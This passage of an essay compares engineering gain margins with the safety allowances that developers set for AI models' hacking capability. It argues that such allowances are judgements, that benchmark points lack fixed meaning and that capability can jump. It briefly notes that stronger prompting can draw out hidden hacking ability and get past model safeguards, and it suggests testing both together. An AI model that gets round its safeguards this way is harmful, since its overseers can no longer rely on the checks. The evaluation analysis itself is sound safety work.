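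An engineering margin measures the distance to a failure, and engineers can check that distance. If they multiply the gain of the dish motor's loop by four, it oscillates. A developer cannot increase a model's hacking ability until a disaster happens and then record the score, so the tier marks where people judge that the risk begins. That judgement may be wrong, and measuring the model more precisely would not reveal the error.

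The units are a problem too. Six decibels is the same change in gain in any loop, but the meaning of ten points on a set of hacking tasks depends on which tasks someone chose. Progress may also be uneven, because a model that acquires a skill most of the tasks require could go from 25% to 60% in one update.

Adding the allowances together raises the same difficulty as using separate gain and phase margins, because the problems they cover can make each other worse. A better prompting method may draw out more of a model's hacking ability and also get past its safeguards. Nobody has an equivalent of the disk margin for evaluations, but testers could at least try stronger prompting and attacks on the safeguards together.

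"Allowance" would describe the Code's requirement more accurately, because the developer chooses it, whereas a loop has its gain margin whether or not anyone measures it. An engineer who recalculated the dish's gain margin after retraining would see that it had shrunk. But a developer's 20-point allowance stays at 20 points after retraining, even if the new version is much easier to push to its limits. The developer has to work out the allowance again for the new version to know whether 20 points is still enough.
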